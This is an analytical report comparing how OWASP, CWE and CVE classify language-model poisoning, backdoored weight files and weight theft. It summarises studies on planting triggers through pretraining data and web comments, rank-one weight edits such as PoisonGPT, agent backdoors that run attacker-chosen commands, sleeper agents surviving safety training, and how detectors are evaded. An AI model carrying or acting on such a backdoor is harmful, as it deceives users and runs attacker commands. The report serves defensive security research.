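| Case | LLM Top 10, 2026 | AI Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants web pages that a developer collects for training | LLM05 | Data poisoning |
| An intruder alters weights on a developer's systems | LLM05 | Development-environment model poisoning |
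| A company downloads a doctored model | LLM04 and LLM05 | Supply-chain model poisoning |
| An intruder overwrites the weights of a model in use | LLM05 | Model poisoning at run time |
| Someone trains a copy on a model's answers | LLM06 | Model exfiltration |
| An intruder downloads a weight file | LLM06, in part | Model leak, during development or at run time |
| An owner removes the safeguards from a downloaded model | LLM05, as fine-tuning subversion | No obvious place |

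The finer divisions matter because the defences are different. The Exchange suggests countering poisoned data with quality checks and with more training data to outweigh the bad examples. A developer can also split the data at random, train several models on the parts and ignore one whose answers differ from the rest, although this works less well as the share of poisoned examples grows.

The Exchange recommends guarding against weight tampering by recording a fingerprint of the approved weights after training and checking the weights against it before each release. This would detect an intruder's edits to the file in between, but not data poisoning, because the bad behaviour would already be in the approved weights.

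For models obtained from outside, the Exchange recommends signatures and records of where the model and its data came from. It acknowledges that these measures are less effective when the records are false or incomplete. OWASP's *2. Input threats* lists copying a model through use and exhausting its resources as separate problems, while the Top 10 combines them.

The Exchange also groups together attacks that require different checks. Its category for the development environment includes edited weights as well as altered code, settings and software libraries. A fingerprint of the original weights would reveal later edits, but a tampered library could interfere with training, and the developer would then fingerprint a model that was already compromised. Catching that requires checking the library.

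Another reason the removal of safeguards fits badly is that the Exchange defines security as preventing unauthorised actions such as access, use and modification. A person who changes their own copy of an open-weight model is usually authorised to do so. The same difficulty arises under the CVE rules.

### The older machine learning list

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10, a 2023 draft covering machine learning in general, separated some of these attacks. It listed data poisoning as ML02, Model Theft as ML05, and the manipulation of a model's parameters, which include its weights, as ML10. *OWASP ML and LLM*, a set of study notes, describes Model Theft as an attacker gaining access to a model's parameters. That description is much closer to the theft of a weights file than anything in Unbounded Consumption.

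The older list appears to be inactive. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a page in an online reference guide, calls it a dormant draft, version 0.3. This is a weak source, but the links between OWASP's own documents also suggest that the list is inactive. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 データおよびモデルポイズニング (Data and Model Poisoning)*, the Japanese translation of its 2025 poisoning entry, still links to the older list's ML07, Transfer Learning Attack, but the list is not among the nine frameworks that Invicti names in the 2026 appendix.

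People still cite the OWASP Machine Learning Security Top 10. In a table of security controls, RAND cites its ML05 entry and the retired LLM10 to justify protecting weights. A team that wants a short label for edited weights or a stolen file can cite the list too, but it is a draft that nobody seems to maintain.

### A short list for application builders

It may be unfair to expect much more from the LLM Top 10. OWASP (2026) presents it as a guide to the most critical risks for applications that run on language models, and the AI Exchange describes it as a deliberately incomplete list meant to raise awareness quickly. Many companies that build such applications rent a model over the internet, so they did not choose its training data and cannot inspect it.

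The Exchange explains that a company's duties depend on how it obtains its model. A company that uses a hosted model is still responsible for its own application, including what the model is allowed to do and how other programs handle its output. A company that runs a downloaded model must also choose a trustworthy one and check the files. A company that trains or fine-tunes a model is also responsible for the data, the training process and the resulting weights.

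The 2026 edition mainly advises building the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model, which is sensible advice for the first kind of company. A coding agent that cannot publish code without human review will do less damage if its model has a backdoor, and the company doesn't need to know how the backdoor got there. For such a company, the lack of detailed guidance on pre-training is therefore an omission but hardly a misfit. The advice is less useful to a developer whose product is the model, because its customers build the surrounding systems.

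The defence is weaker for theft. Many application builders fine-tune models on their own records and store the weights themselves, so weight theft directly concerns them. They were also among those best able to act on the old entry, which began with access control. Removing that entry deprived OWASP's intended readers of a useful warning. The 2025 poisoning entry has a smaller inconsistency, since it advises readers to monitor a model's prediction error during training, which a company that rents a model cannot do.

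The list also reaches people it was not designed for. OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads of the new edition in the first 48 hours. Respan says auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's guidance as a baseline, although it has no legal force. Respan also points out that testers need access to the build process to assess supply chain risks and poisoning, and recommends reporting a category as untested if they lacked the access to assess it. Otherwise a supplier could advertise a clean result against the OWASP list even if testers had only chatted with its product and nobody had checked where the weights came from.

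In December 2025, OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model can use tools and act with some independence, because the original list no longer covered their problems adequately. Developers who train models could make a similar case for their own list. For now, OWASP is working on connecting existing lists. Its *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. This should help a team that already has a category find the matching controls in other frameworks, but a team whose weight file has been stolen would still have to choose a category first.

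## Data poisoning

The catalogues treat poisoned training data differently depending partly on where someone finds the poison. It may be on a public web page, in a shared dataset or in a finished model, each with a different owner and each needing a different repair.

### What counts as poisoning

Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike ordinary errors in training data, although the results can look alike. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) covers a programme on hidden backdoors that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran from 2020. It describes "natural" trojans that nobody planted, such as a model that always associates cows with grass because its training pictures showed them together. An attacker may be able to exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, and someone who has only the finished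 model may not be able to tell the two apart. The developer's repair is similar either way, but only poisoning gives a reason to look for more of the same attacker's work.

Prompt injection happens later than data poisoning, when the model is in use. The attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page that a coding agent opens. The weights stay the same, and the attack ends once the text is no longer in the model's input. Poisoned text changes the weights during training, so deleting it afterwards doesn't repair the model. The same web page could be used for both attacks.

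Many applications also retrieve documents from a store and give them to the model along with the user's question. An attacker who plants a false document there can change the answers without touching the model, and the owner can undo the damage by deleting the document. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) classify this attack as prompt injection, while OWASP classifies it as poisoning in its 2026 list. The guide's classification seems better for a defender because it groups the attack with others that leave the model intact.

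### How planted text becomes a backdoor

Poisoning relies on ordinary pre-training, in which a program slightly adjusts the weights after each attempt to predict the next token (a word or part of one). If planted documents contain an unusual phrase followed by a certain behaviour, the model will predict that behaviour poorly the first time it processes the phrase. The program then adjusts the weights to make the behaviour a little more likely after the phrase.

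Billions of other passages also change the weights, but hardly any contain the phrase, so almost nothing trains the model away from the continuation. After enough repetitions, the phrase becomes a trigger that produces the behaviour by itself.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data for models of up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were fine-tuned into chatbots. If an attack's success depends on the share of data poisoned, the biggest models should be the hardest to poison, because even 0.1% of their training data is a huge amount of text.

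Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic or the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

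The backdoor was fairly harmless and made the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The team chose this effect partly because they could measure it without fine-tuning the model first. They measured it by perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, and regarded an increase of more than 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size, but 100 documents were not enough.

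The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. The last column below shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success required poisoning the same share of the training data as for the smallest model.

| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed at a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
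| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the 0.1% that Zhang and colleagues used, the largest model would have needed about 155,000 documents of this length. If the number of documents needed is constant, the attacker's work stays the same as models grow, while the developer collects data from more places where someone could plant a document. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may make up for the poisoned documents being a smaller share of the training data.

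They found the same pattern in two smaller sets of experiments. In the first, they trained an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the second, they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The figure of 250 applies to one very simple behaviour, and a subtler one might need many more. The largest model tested was small by current standards. The team put the poison straight into the training set, so they did not test whether an outsider could get it there. They also did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives the fine-tuning and safety training that a commercial model receives.

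### From the web into a training set

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) had already described two ways an outsider could get text into a training set. An attacker could take over expired web domains that a dataset still pointed to, or edit Wikipedia shortly before someone took a snapshot of it. Both require the attacker to know which sources a developer uses.

An attacker needs less knowledge to poison data through comment sections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a planted comment would end up in training data. The researchers didn't post on real sites, but replaced existing comments with their own text in archived pages from Common Crawl, a public copy of much of the web. About 3.4% of the pages had comments, 72% of the planted comments survived the page's conversion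 to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that a planted comment would reach the training data on about 0.13% of pages.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned ones into the training set. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting, but they may overestimate the threat. Their comments averaged about 38 words, while the 250 documents in the earlier study averaged more than a thousand, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction as much poisoned text. The estimate also doesn't account for sites that would block a flood of automated posts. The filters came from a single openly published pipeline, and nobody outside the large companies knows whether theirs are stricter.

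### Whether later training removes the backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors persist comes from the 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments by Hubinger and colleagues. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), their backdoors survived fine-tuning, training on human ratings and even adversarial training, in which developers search for bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer than they were. But the researchers installed these backdoors themselves by fine-tuning, which gave them much more control over the model than someone posting on the web would have.

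Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, came closer to the web attacker's position. They poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token training set and trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on it. They then trained each model in three further stages, using only clean data, to make it an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from an address the attacker controls.

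The finished 4-billion-parameter agent issued the malicious command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which can occur naturally. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1% of prompts. A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, which is generous to the attacker but reasonable for a product with many users. When the trigger was a rare string, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the poisoning.

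Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much less poison. With 0.0005% of the data poisoned, or 2,500 documents, the largest agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 study. The two experiments differ too much for a strict comparison, but a harmful action that has to survive three more stages of training does seem much harder to plant. The 1.4% comes from a single run, and a run with twenty times as much poison scored 0.8%, so the exact figures at these low rates are not very reliable.

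Graf and colleagues report a more reassuring result. They planted a preference for one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. At the highest dose, their 1.3-billion-parameter model favoured the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did, but ordinary fine-tuning cut the difference to 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in Hu and colleagues' experiments larger models kept more. The results may differ because the planted preference had no trigger and applied to every question on the subject, so ordinary training could weaken it. Clean examples rarely contain a trigger, so they rarely correct the behaviour it sets off.

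Clean training can sometimes switch off a triggered backdoor too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that made models comply with harmful requests. Poisoning just 90 of the 4,500 refusal examples (2%) made it work more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean training on human preferences deactivated it. Hu and colleagues used the same kind of training, but it had almost no effect on their backdoor. This may be because the preference training dealt directly with harmful requests but had little to do with running commands. If so, a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't count on routine training to remove it.

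### Looking for a trigger

A company with a suspect model can search for the trigger, and the tools for this are improving. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for open-weight models. The scanner tries to make the model reproduce pieces of the poisoned text it memorised, then tests recurring strings as possible triggers. It doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's aim. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that it can miss triggers that vary or depend on context. In a test with six models that wrote insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all.

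The scanner's approach fails if the model rarely repeats what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 unprompted outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for triggers without running the model. The method compares a fine-tuned model with the original and picks out the token to which the changed weights respond most unusually. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors Khilar counted, in two families of small models. It failed against an attacker who trained the model to evade this particular test without weakening the backdoor. The method also needs a trusted original, which may not exist if the poison entered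 during pre-training.

The benchmark study *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but that none reliably reveals the backdoor itself. A flag may be enough to justify a warning in a catalogue, but users would still know little about which inputs to avoid. Reese and colleagues concluded that analyzing the weights works best on small models and is much less effective on large ones. They also consider it an unsolved problem to completely remove a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance.

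### Three places to find the poison

The catalogues have to classify whatever someone reports. Suppose three researchers each report a case of data poisoning. The first found planted comments on a public web page. The second found tampered examples in a fine-tuning dataset with a named maintainer. The third found a backdoor in a finished model and doesn't know how it got there.

| | Web page | Dataset | Finished model |
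|---|---|---|---|
| Product | None that anyone can name | The dataset, in certain versions | The model, by its release name |
| Supplier | Unknown developers; the site's owner supplies no model | The maintainer | The developer, or whoever uploaded the model |
| Fix | Remove the comments and keep archived copies out of training | Publish a clean version and warn users | Replace the weights, probably after retraining |
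| OWASP, 2026 | LLM05, poisoning | LLM05, and LLM04, supply chain | LLM05, and LLM04 if it came from outside |
| CWE 4.20 | No entry | No entry for the poison; perhaps CWE-862, missing authorisation, for how the attacker got in | No entry for the cause |
| CVE | Very unlikely | Possible | Possible, with the best case of the three |

In the web page case, the researcher cannot fix the problem. The site's owner can delete the comments, but an archive may have copied them months ago, and developers may already have trained on the archive. Nobody outside the developers knows which models, if any, were trained on the page, so there is no product to name in a CVE record. If the attacker had used a bug in the site's software to bypass a login, that bug could have its own CVE record, but an open comment form is working as intended.

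OWASP's poisoning entry covers poisoned web pages, but it has no place to record which page contains which poison. A shared blocklist of pages would be more useful to developers than a category or a vulnerability record, but none of the catalogues is meant to be one.

The dataset is much closer to ordinary software, because it has versions, a maintainer who can correct it and users who could be warned. It is comparable to the malicious LiteLLM package of March 2026, which a CNA may treat as a vulnerability. To treat a poisoned dataset the same way, a CNA would first have to accept that a dataset is a product.

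The comparison does not extend to the fix. Someone who installed the bad LiteLLM package could replace it with a good one, but downloading a corrected dataset does not help someone who trained on the bad one unless they train again. If they have already released a model, it would need its own record, because its users have probably never heard of the dataset.

The finished model fits a CVE record, as the invented coding model does, even if nobody finds out how the poison got in. The supplier can withdraw the model or, if it knows when the poisoning happened, retrain from weights saved before then. Until the supplier does either, users can limit what the model is allowed to do.

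More specialised schemes don't divide data poisoning this way either. Kiribuchi and colleagues matched five codes in NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to data poisoning. These codes separate targeted attacks from backdoors, for example, but don't separate poisoning a public page from poisoning a maintained dataset. This is reasonable for researchers studying how attacks work, but less helpful to someone deciding whom to warn.

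### The supply-chain objection

Many security specialists would treat data poisoning as an ordinary supply-chain security problem. Software companies have long depended on components they did not write, and they manage the risk by choosing suppliers carefully, recording where each component came from and checking signatures. *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft article by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), describes poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) as supply-chain attacks on coding agents.

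The objection is largely right about the dataset. A maintainer who signs each version makes later tampering easy to detect, and a company that trains only on signed versions is safer. The OWASP supply chain entry already gives useful advice on this. A new category would add little defence against someone who breaks into a server and swaps the files.

Signatures don't help when the harmful content was there before anyone signed the data. A record of origin can accurately show that a passage came from a certain page on a certain day, even if an attacker planted it through the site's comment form. The record can also be accurate for poisoned examples that a contractor wrote and submitted through the proper channel.

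Software has this problem too, as a defender of the objection could point out. In June 2026, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked publishing credentials and released malicious versions of 32 software packages with integrity signatures attached.

But software has a second line of defence. Once people suspect a package, they can read or scan its code, find the malicious part and publish a clean build, often the same day. Text planted in training data can be ordinary prose that breaks no rule, and a filter would have to pick it out from billions of passages. Hu and colleagues point out that the filter would need to catch nearly all of it, because an attack needs so little poison. Even once the text is found, retraining a large model without it can take weeks.

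Provenance can still help developers judge how risky a passage is, even though a genuine source isn't necessarily safe. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post, processing comments separately from the main text, and comparing copies of a page over time to spot new additions.

Records of where training data came from may be most valuable after someone has found the poison. A developer that kept them could search for the planted page, learn which of its models had trained on it and estimate how far back retraining would need to start. It could then test those models and name any affected ones in a CVE record. Without such records, the researcher who found the page wouldn't know which developers to notify.

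## Edited and backdoored weight files

An attacker who can change a finished weight file doesn't need to poison the training data. The altered file may contain code that runs as soon as someone loads it, or its weights may make the model misbehave in use. People call both kinds of file "malicious models", but software security catalogues deal well only with the first.

### Code that runs when the file loads

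PyTorch is a software library that many developers use to train and run models. Its traditional file format can hold both a model's weights and instructions for rebuilding the model, and a computer loading the file will also follow any instructions an attacker has added. Programmers call the rebuilding step deserialization. CWE-502, "Deserialization of Untrusted Data", covers programs that deserialize data without checking it properly.

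PyTorch's "weights_only" setting is meant to make loading safe by blocking almost everything except the weights. Ji'an Zhou found that a malicious file could run commands on the computer even with this setting on. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434* reproduces Zhou's advisory, in which Zhou notes that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe. Users who had followed the official advice were also exposed.

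The flaw fit easily into the existing catalogues. According to OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), GitHub assigned the identifier and classified the flaw as CWE-502. The record, published on 18 April 2025, lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and 2.6.0 as the fixed version. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists scores of 9.3 under CVSS 4.0 and 9.8 under version 3. MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML* includes CWE-502 among the ordinary weaknesses common in AI products. That seems right, because the bug had nothing to do with what any model had learned.

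Developers can avoid the problem with a file format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and their labels but no instructions. A backdoor in the weights would survive conversion, because the converter copies every number exactly, including the altered ones.

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that CVE records should nearly always be about the software that loads or uses a model. Before assigning an identifier to a model itself, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is particular to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it.

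A weight file with a planted backdoor passes both tests. NVIDIA more or less accepts this for backdoors planted through training data, which it calls a "narrow exception", but it leaves tampered weights to supply-chain controls. It's hard to see why, since someone who installs an edited file has the same problem as someone who installs a poisoned one, and may not be able to tell whether the file was edited or poisoned.

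### Editing a single fact

The best-known method of weight editing came out of research on where models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. A model like this will complete a sentence about where the Space Needle is with "Seattle". The team scrambled the model's internal representation of the subject (here, the Space Needle), which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. They then restored one internal state at a time and found that a single state, in layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points.

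Most of that effect came from the layer's feed-forward part, which passes each token through two matrices in turn. Meng and colleagues treated the second matrix as a lookup table. A vector that represents the subject, called the key, goes in, and a vector that represents what the model knows about the subject, called the value, comes out. To change a fact, they add a correction to the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^T k_*}$$

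| Term | What it is | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| $W$ | The original matrix | Holds the existing associations |
| $k_*$ | The key for the subject, averaged over several short texts that end with its name | Selects the subject whose fact will change |
| $v_*$ | A new value, which the method finds by a search | Makes the model give the new answer when the layer outputs it |
| $C$ | A summary of the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text | Limits the effect on other facts |
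| $\Lambda$ | The gap between the new value and the one the matrix gives now, after scaling | Supplies the missing amount |

Multiplying the new matrix by the key gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)$, which equals $v_*$, so the lookup returns the new value exactly. The correction is called "rank-one" because it is the product of one column and one row. It may slightly alter every number in this matrix, but the model's other matrices don't change. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

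### PoisonGPT

In 2023 the security company Mithril used this method to show how an attacker could spread a falsehood through a popular model. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe changing one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. When a user asked who first set foot on the moon, the edited model named Yuri Gagarin, but it answered another question correctly.

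Mithril uploaded the model to Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was only for research, but did not mention the false fact. Hugging Face disabled the repository after Mithril admitted what it had done. Only EleutherAI's administrators could upload files to its real page, so the deception relied on careless users overlooking the misspelling.

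The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin conclude that evaluations can hardly detect such edits. ToxiGen wouldn't be expected to detect a false claim about the moon, though, and a quiz on the history of spaceflight might have caught it immediately. Their conclusion is still reasonable, because an attacker can choose any fact and no quiz can cover them all. Mithril also had a commercial interest in this conclusion, because it had a tool to sell for certifying where models come from.

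PoisonGPT would give the wrong answer to anyone who asked about the moon landing, with no secret trigger needed, so it wasn't strictly a backdoor. There is also no evidence that it misled anybody.

### From false facts to commands

More recent edits make a model act rather than misinform its users. In the Microsoft study *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models that run commands on a computer by changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, the small units inside its feed-forward layers. The trigger could be an ordinary string, such as a date or a company's name, and when it appeared, the model issued a command the attacker had chosen.

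In an 8-billion-parameter model, seven edited neurons produced the command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. Preparing the edit took only 23 example sessions. A 27-billion-parameter model was harder to control; the edit worked in 51% of cases with 23 examples and in 84% with about 2,400. This larger model, once edited, still scored close to the original on a mathematics contest and a benchmark of command-line tasks, which are much more relevant tests for an agent than ToxiGen was for PoisonGPT. The edit can only produce a short command, but that command can download a longer program, so the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

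Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, changed about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.8 billion parameters. The edit took 332 seconds and made the model print a marker word when given a trigger. On eight reference prompts, the edited model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position checked. Eight prompts are too few to show that users would notice no difference, and printing a marker word is harmless. Tanveer also got models to produce text formatted as a tool request, but did not show that any program would act on it.

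In all of these cases the attacker must get the altered file to a user, for example by uploading it as a compressed or adapted copy of a popular model. Zeng and colleagues also warn that an insider at the developer could change the weights before release. That would be much harder to arrange, but it would reach everyone who uses the model.

### Looking for edits

*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), an early study of detection, compared several classifiers that judged whether a model's answer came from an edit. It reports that they worked reliably, even with little training data. But a defender needed to know which facts to check, and the study left open whether anyone could tell that a model had been edited.

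Later work starts from the weights. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that a rank-one edit tends to make the model favor the new answer very strongly. A standard technique splits a matrix into simple components ordered by size, and the edit is often concentrated in the largest few. Removing those components can restore the original answer, even if the defender doesn't have the original file or know what the attacker changed.

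Reversing the edit worked for 94% of edits on GPT-2 XL, but for only 80% on Llama 3 and 63% on Qwen2.5, which are newer models. On Qwen2.5, the planted answer still came out in about a quarter of cases. Youssef and colleagues also trained a model to identify the planted answer from the edited matrix, and it was right for 99% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 91% on Qwen2.5. On GPT-J, the model behind PoisonGPT, they identified 98% of planted answers and reversed 80% of edits. An edit like PoisonGPT's might therefore be fairly easy to find today, at least for someone who suspects the right matrix. However, the detector was trained on 600 edits made with a known method, and an attacker could use a different one.

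Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for their own kind of edit. It flagged 91.4% of edited models without a clean copy, and wrongly flagged 9.7% of clean ones. That would be a good result for a developer checking one suspicious file, but on a site where one file in a thousand has such an edit, the detector would produce about 97 false alarms per thousand files and at most one correct detection.

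General-purpose models make fewer false accusations but rarely clear a model. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, reports that GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models with edited neurons and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited public models, Opus flagged two, while Astra flagged one and gave no verdict on the other 102. Tanveer's scanner had a similar problem. It identified four of five backdoored files but labelled the fifth and all 17 clean files "suspicious", which does little to help a team decide whether it can install a model.

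Bulut tested a different approach on backdoors introduced by fine-tuning. The backdoors made a small coding model send web requests to the wrong address when a trigger appeared. A script compared each fine-tuned model with a trusted original and listed the tokens that the changes affected most. A language model then read this list and a short description of the fine-tuning's purpose, and flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

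The approach found none of the 48 backdoors in LoRA add-on files, or adapters, and missed every backdoor that altered just one character of the address. The same language model did better when it compared the outputs of the original and the fine-tuned model on six sample tasks, flagging 46 of the 47 models and 41 of the 48 adapters. Reading the weights is therefore not clearly better than running the model, and Bulut didn't test either method against an attacker who knew about it.

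Khilar tested an attacker who trained models to evade his method for finding triggers, and the method failed. But in all eight of those models, the trigger still ranked first at some point in the weights. The attacker had defeated only the way the method combined its readings. A version that combined them better might recover the trigger, at least until someone trained a model against that version too.

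### The xz backdoor

The closest parallel to a backdoored weight file in ordinary software is probably the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. NVD's *CVE-2024-3094* describes malicious code in the official release packages from version 5.6.0 on. The build process extracted precompiled code from a disguised test file and used it to change functions in liblzma, the compression library. Data from other software that used the library could then pass through the attacker's code.

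This backdoor received a CVE identifier on 29 March 2024. Red Hat, a Linux company, classified it as CWE-506, "Embedded Malicious Code". GCVE (2024), a public vulnerability database, lists the affected versions as 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and INCIBE's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024) gives the maximum severity score of 10.0. Inventive HQ's *CVE-2024-3094* (2024), a lookup page, also lists CWE-506 for CVE-2026-48027, which concerns a malicious release of the programming tool Nx Console in May 2026.

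These records undermine NVIDIA's reason for keeping tampered weights out of CVE. The xz backdoor was clearly a supply-chain attack, and it got a CVE identifier because users needed to know which versions to remove. Someone with a backdoored weight file needs the same kind of warning.

Like the bad xz packages, a backdoored weight file may come from a source users trust, works well enough to pass routine tests, and causes harm in a larger product that depends on it. CWE-506 fits it better than CWE-502 because the harmful content is deliberate and doesn't depend on careless loading. However, a CNA would have to accept that weights can count as "code". CWE-506 is also not among the 17 weaknesses in MITRE's guide to AI, so an analyst who relies on the guide won't find it.

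The parallel is weaker on the details that a record and a repair require.

| | xz Utils | A backdoored weight file |
|---|---|---|
| Where the change is | In a named file that people can take apart | In numbers that may differ from the original everywhere |
| Evidence of intent | Disguised and deliberately obscured code | A change that may look like a legitimate update |
| Affected versions | 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 | One exact file, plus copies with other names and formats |
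| Products built on it | Most could switch to a clean library | Each may contain its own altered copy of the weights |

Investigators can sometimes find the change. Zeng and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and compression alter weights broadly, while their backdoor altered a few sets of numbers by a lot. Someone with the original weights can look for that pattern, but it may not help with a backdoor from ordinary fine-tuning, which can be spread over many layers. Even an investigator who knows which numbers changed can't tell from them what they are for, whereas people could read the xz code and work out what it did.

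Programmers can also check an official release by rebuilding the program from its published source and comparing the two. AI has no good equivalent. Huynh and Hardouin explain that reproducing a model's weights is practically impossible, even if the developer publishes the data and code, because small random differences in hardware and software produce different weights. Retraining a large model would also cost far too much.

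Intent is harder to prove. It's difficult to think of an innocent reason for hiding a program in a test file, but the method behind PoisonGPT can also correct a model that names the wrong chancellor of Germany. In Bulut's experiment, the language model flagged only one of the 47 models when the new web address was described as the team's request, although the weights were the same as before. A reviewer without such a description has no reliable way to tell sabotage from a customer's request.

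A CNA may not need to determine intent. Under the CVE rules, intent matters for deciding whether someone modified a product to make it malicious. But a coding model that sends data to the wrong address when its input contains a certain phrase violates its users' security policy whatever the reason, and a researcher can demonstrate the violation by running the model.

An affected weight file is easier to name than many older programs were, because a hash identifies it exactly, but the hash identifies only that file. If someone compresses the model or fine-tunes it slightly, the result has a new hash. The backdoor may still work, though Tanveer notes that its survival through fine-tuning, merging or conversion has to be tested in each case. Copies of the backdoored xz library also lingered, and the NVD record links to an article about software images that still contained it. However, a scanner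 can recognise a known bad library wherever it appears, and there is no comparable way to recognise an altered backdoor in hundreds of models derived from the original.

Tanveer also compares the roughly two years of social engineering behind the xz attack with the 332 seconds needed for his marker word. He calls the comparison illustrative, and it makes the weight attack look easier than it would be. The two years went into winning the xz project's trust. An attacker who wanted to put an edited file on a major developer's official page would also have to gain access first, which could take just as long. Judging from these figures, though, the technical part of the work now seems to take little time.

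### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

A user can compare hashes to check whether their file is the same as the one the publisher described. This works well if the published hash comes from somewhere the attacker can't change. If a malicious page provides both the file and its hash, the two will match.

A signature is stronger because it connects the file to whoever holds a certain private key. If an intruder replaces a signed model on a download server, anyone who checks the signature will notice. The same check would have protected users from PoisonGPT only if they had required EleutherAI's signature specifically, because the similarly named "EleuterAI" could have validly signed its own file.

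Signing only the weights is not enough either. OWASP's *Development-time threats* explains that a model comes with other files, including its settings, its vocabulary and sometimes program code, and that changing any of them may alter its behavior. OWASP therefore recommends checking them all. Otherwise, an attacker who can't change the weights might get a similar result by editing a settings file.

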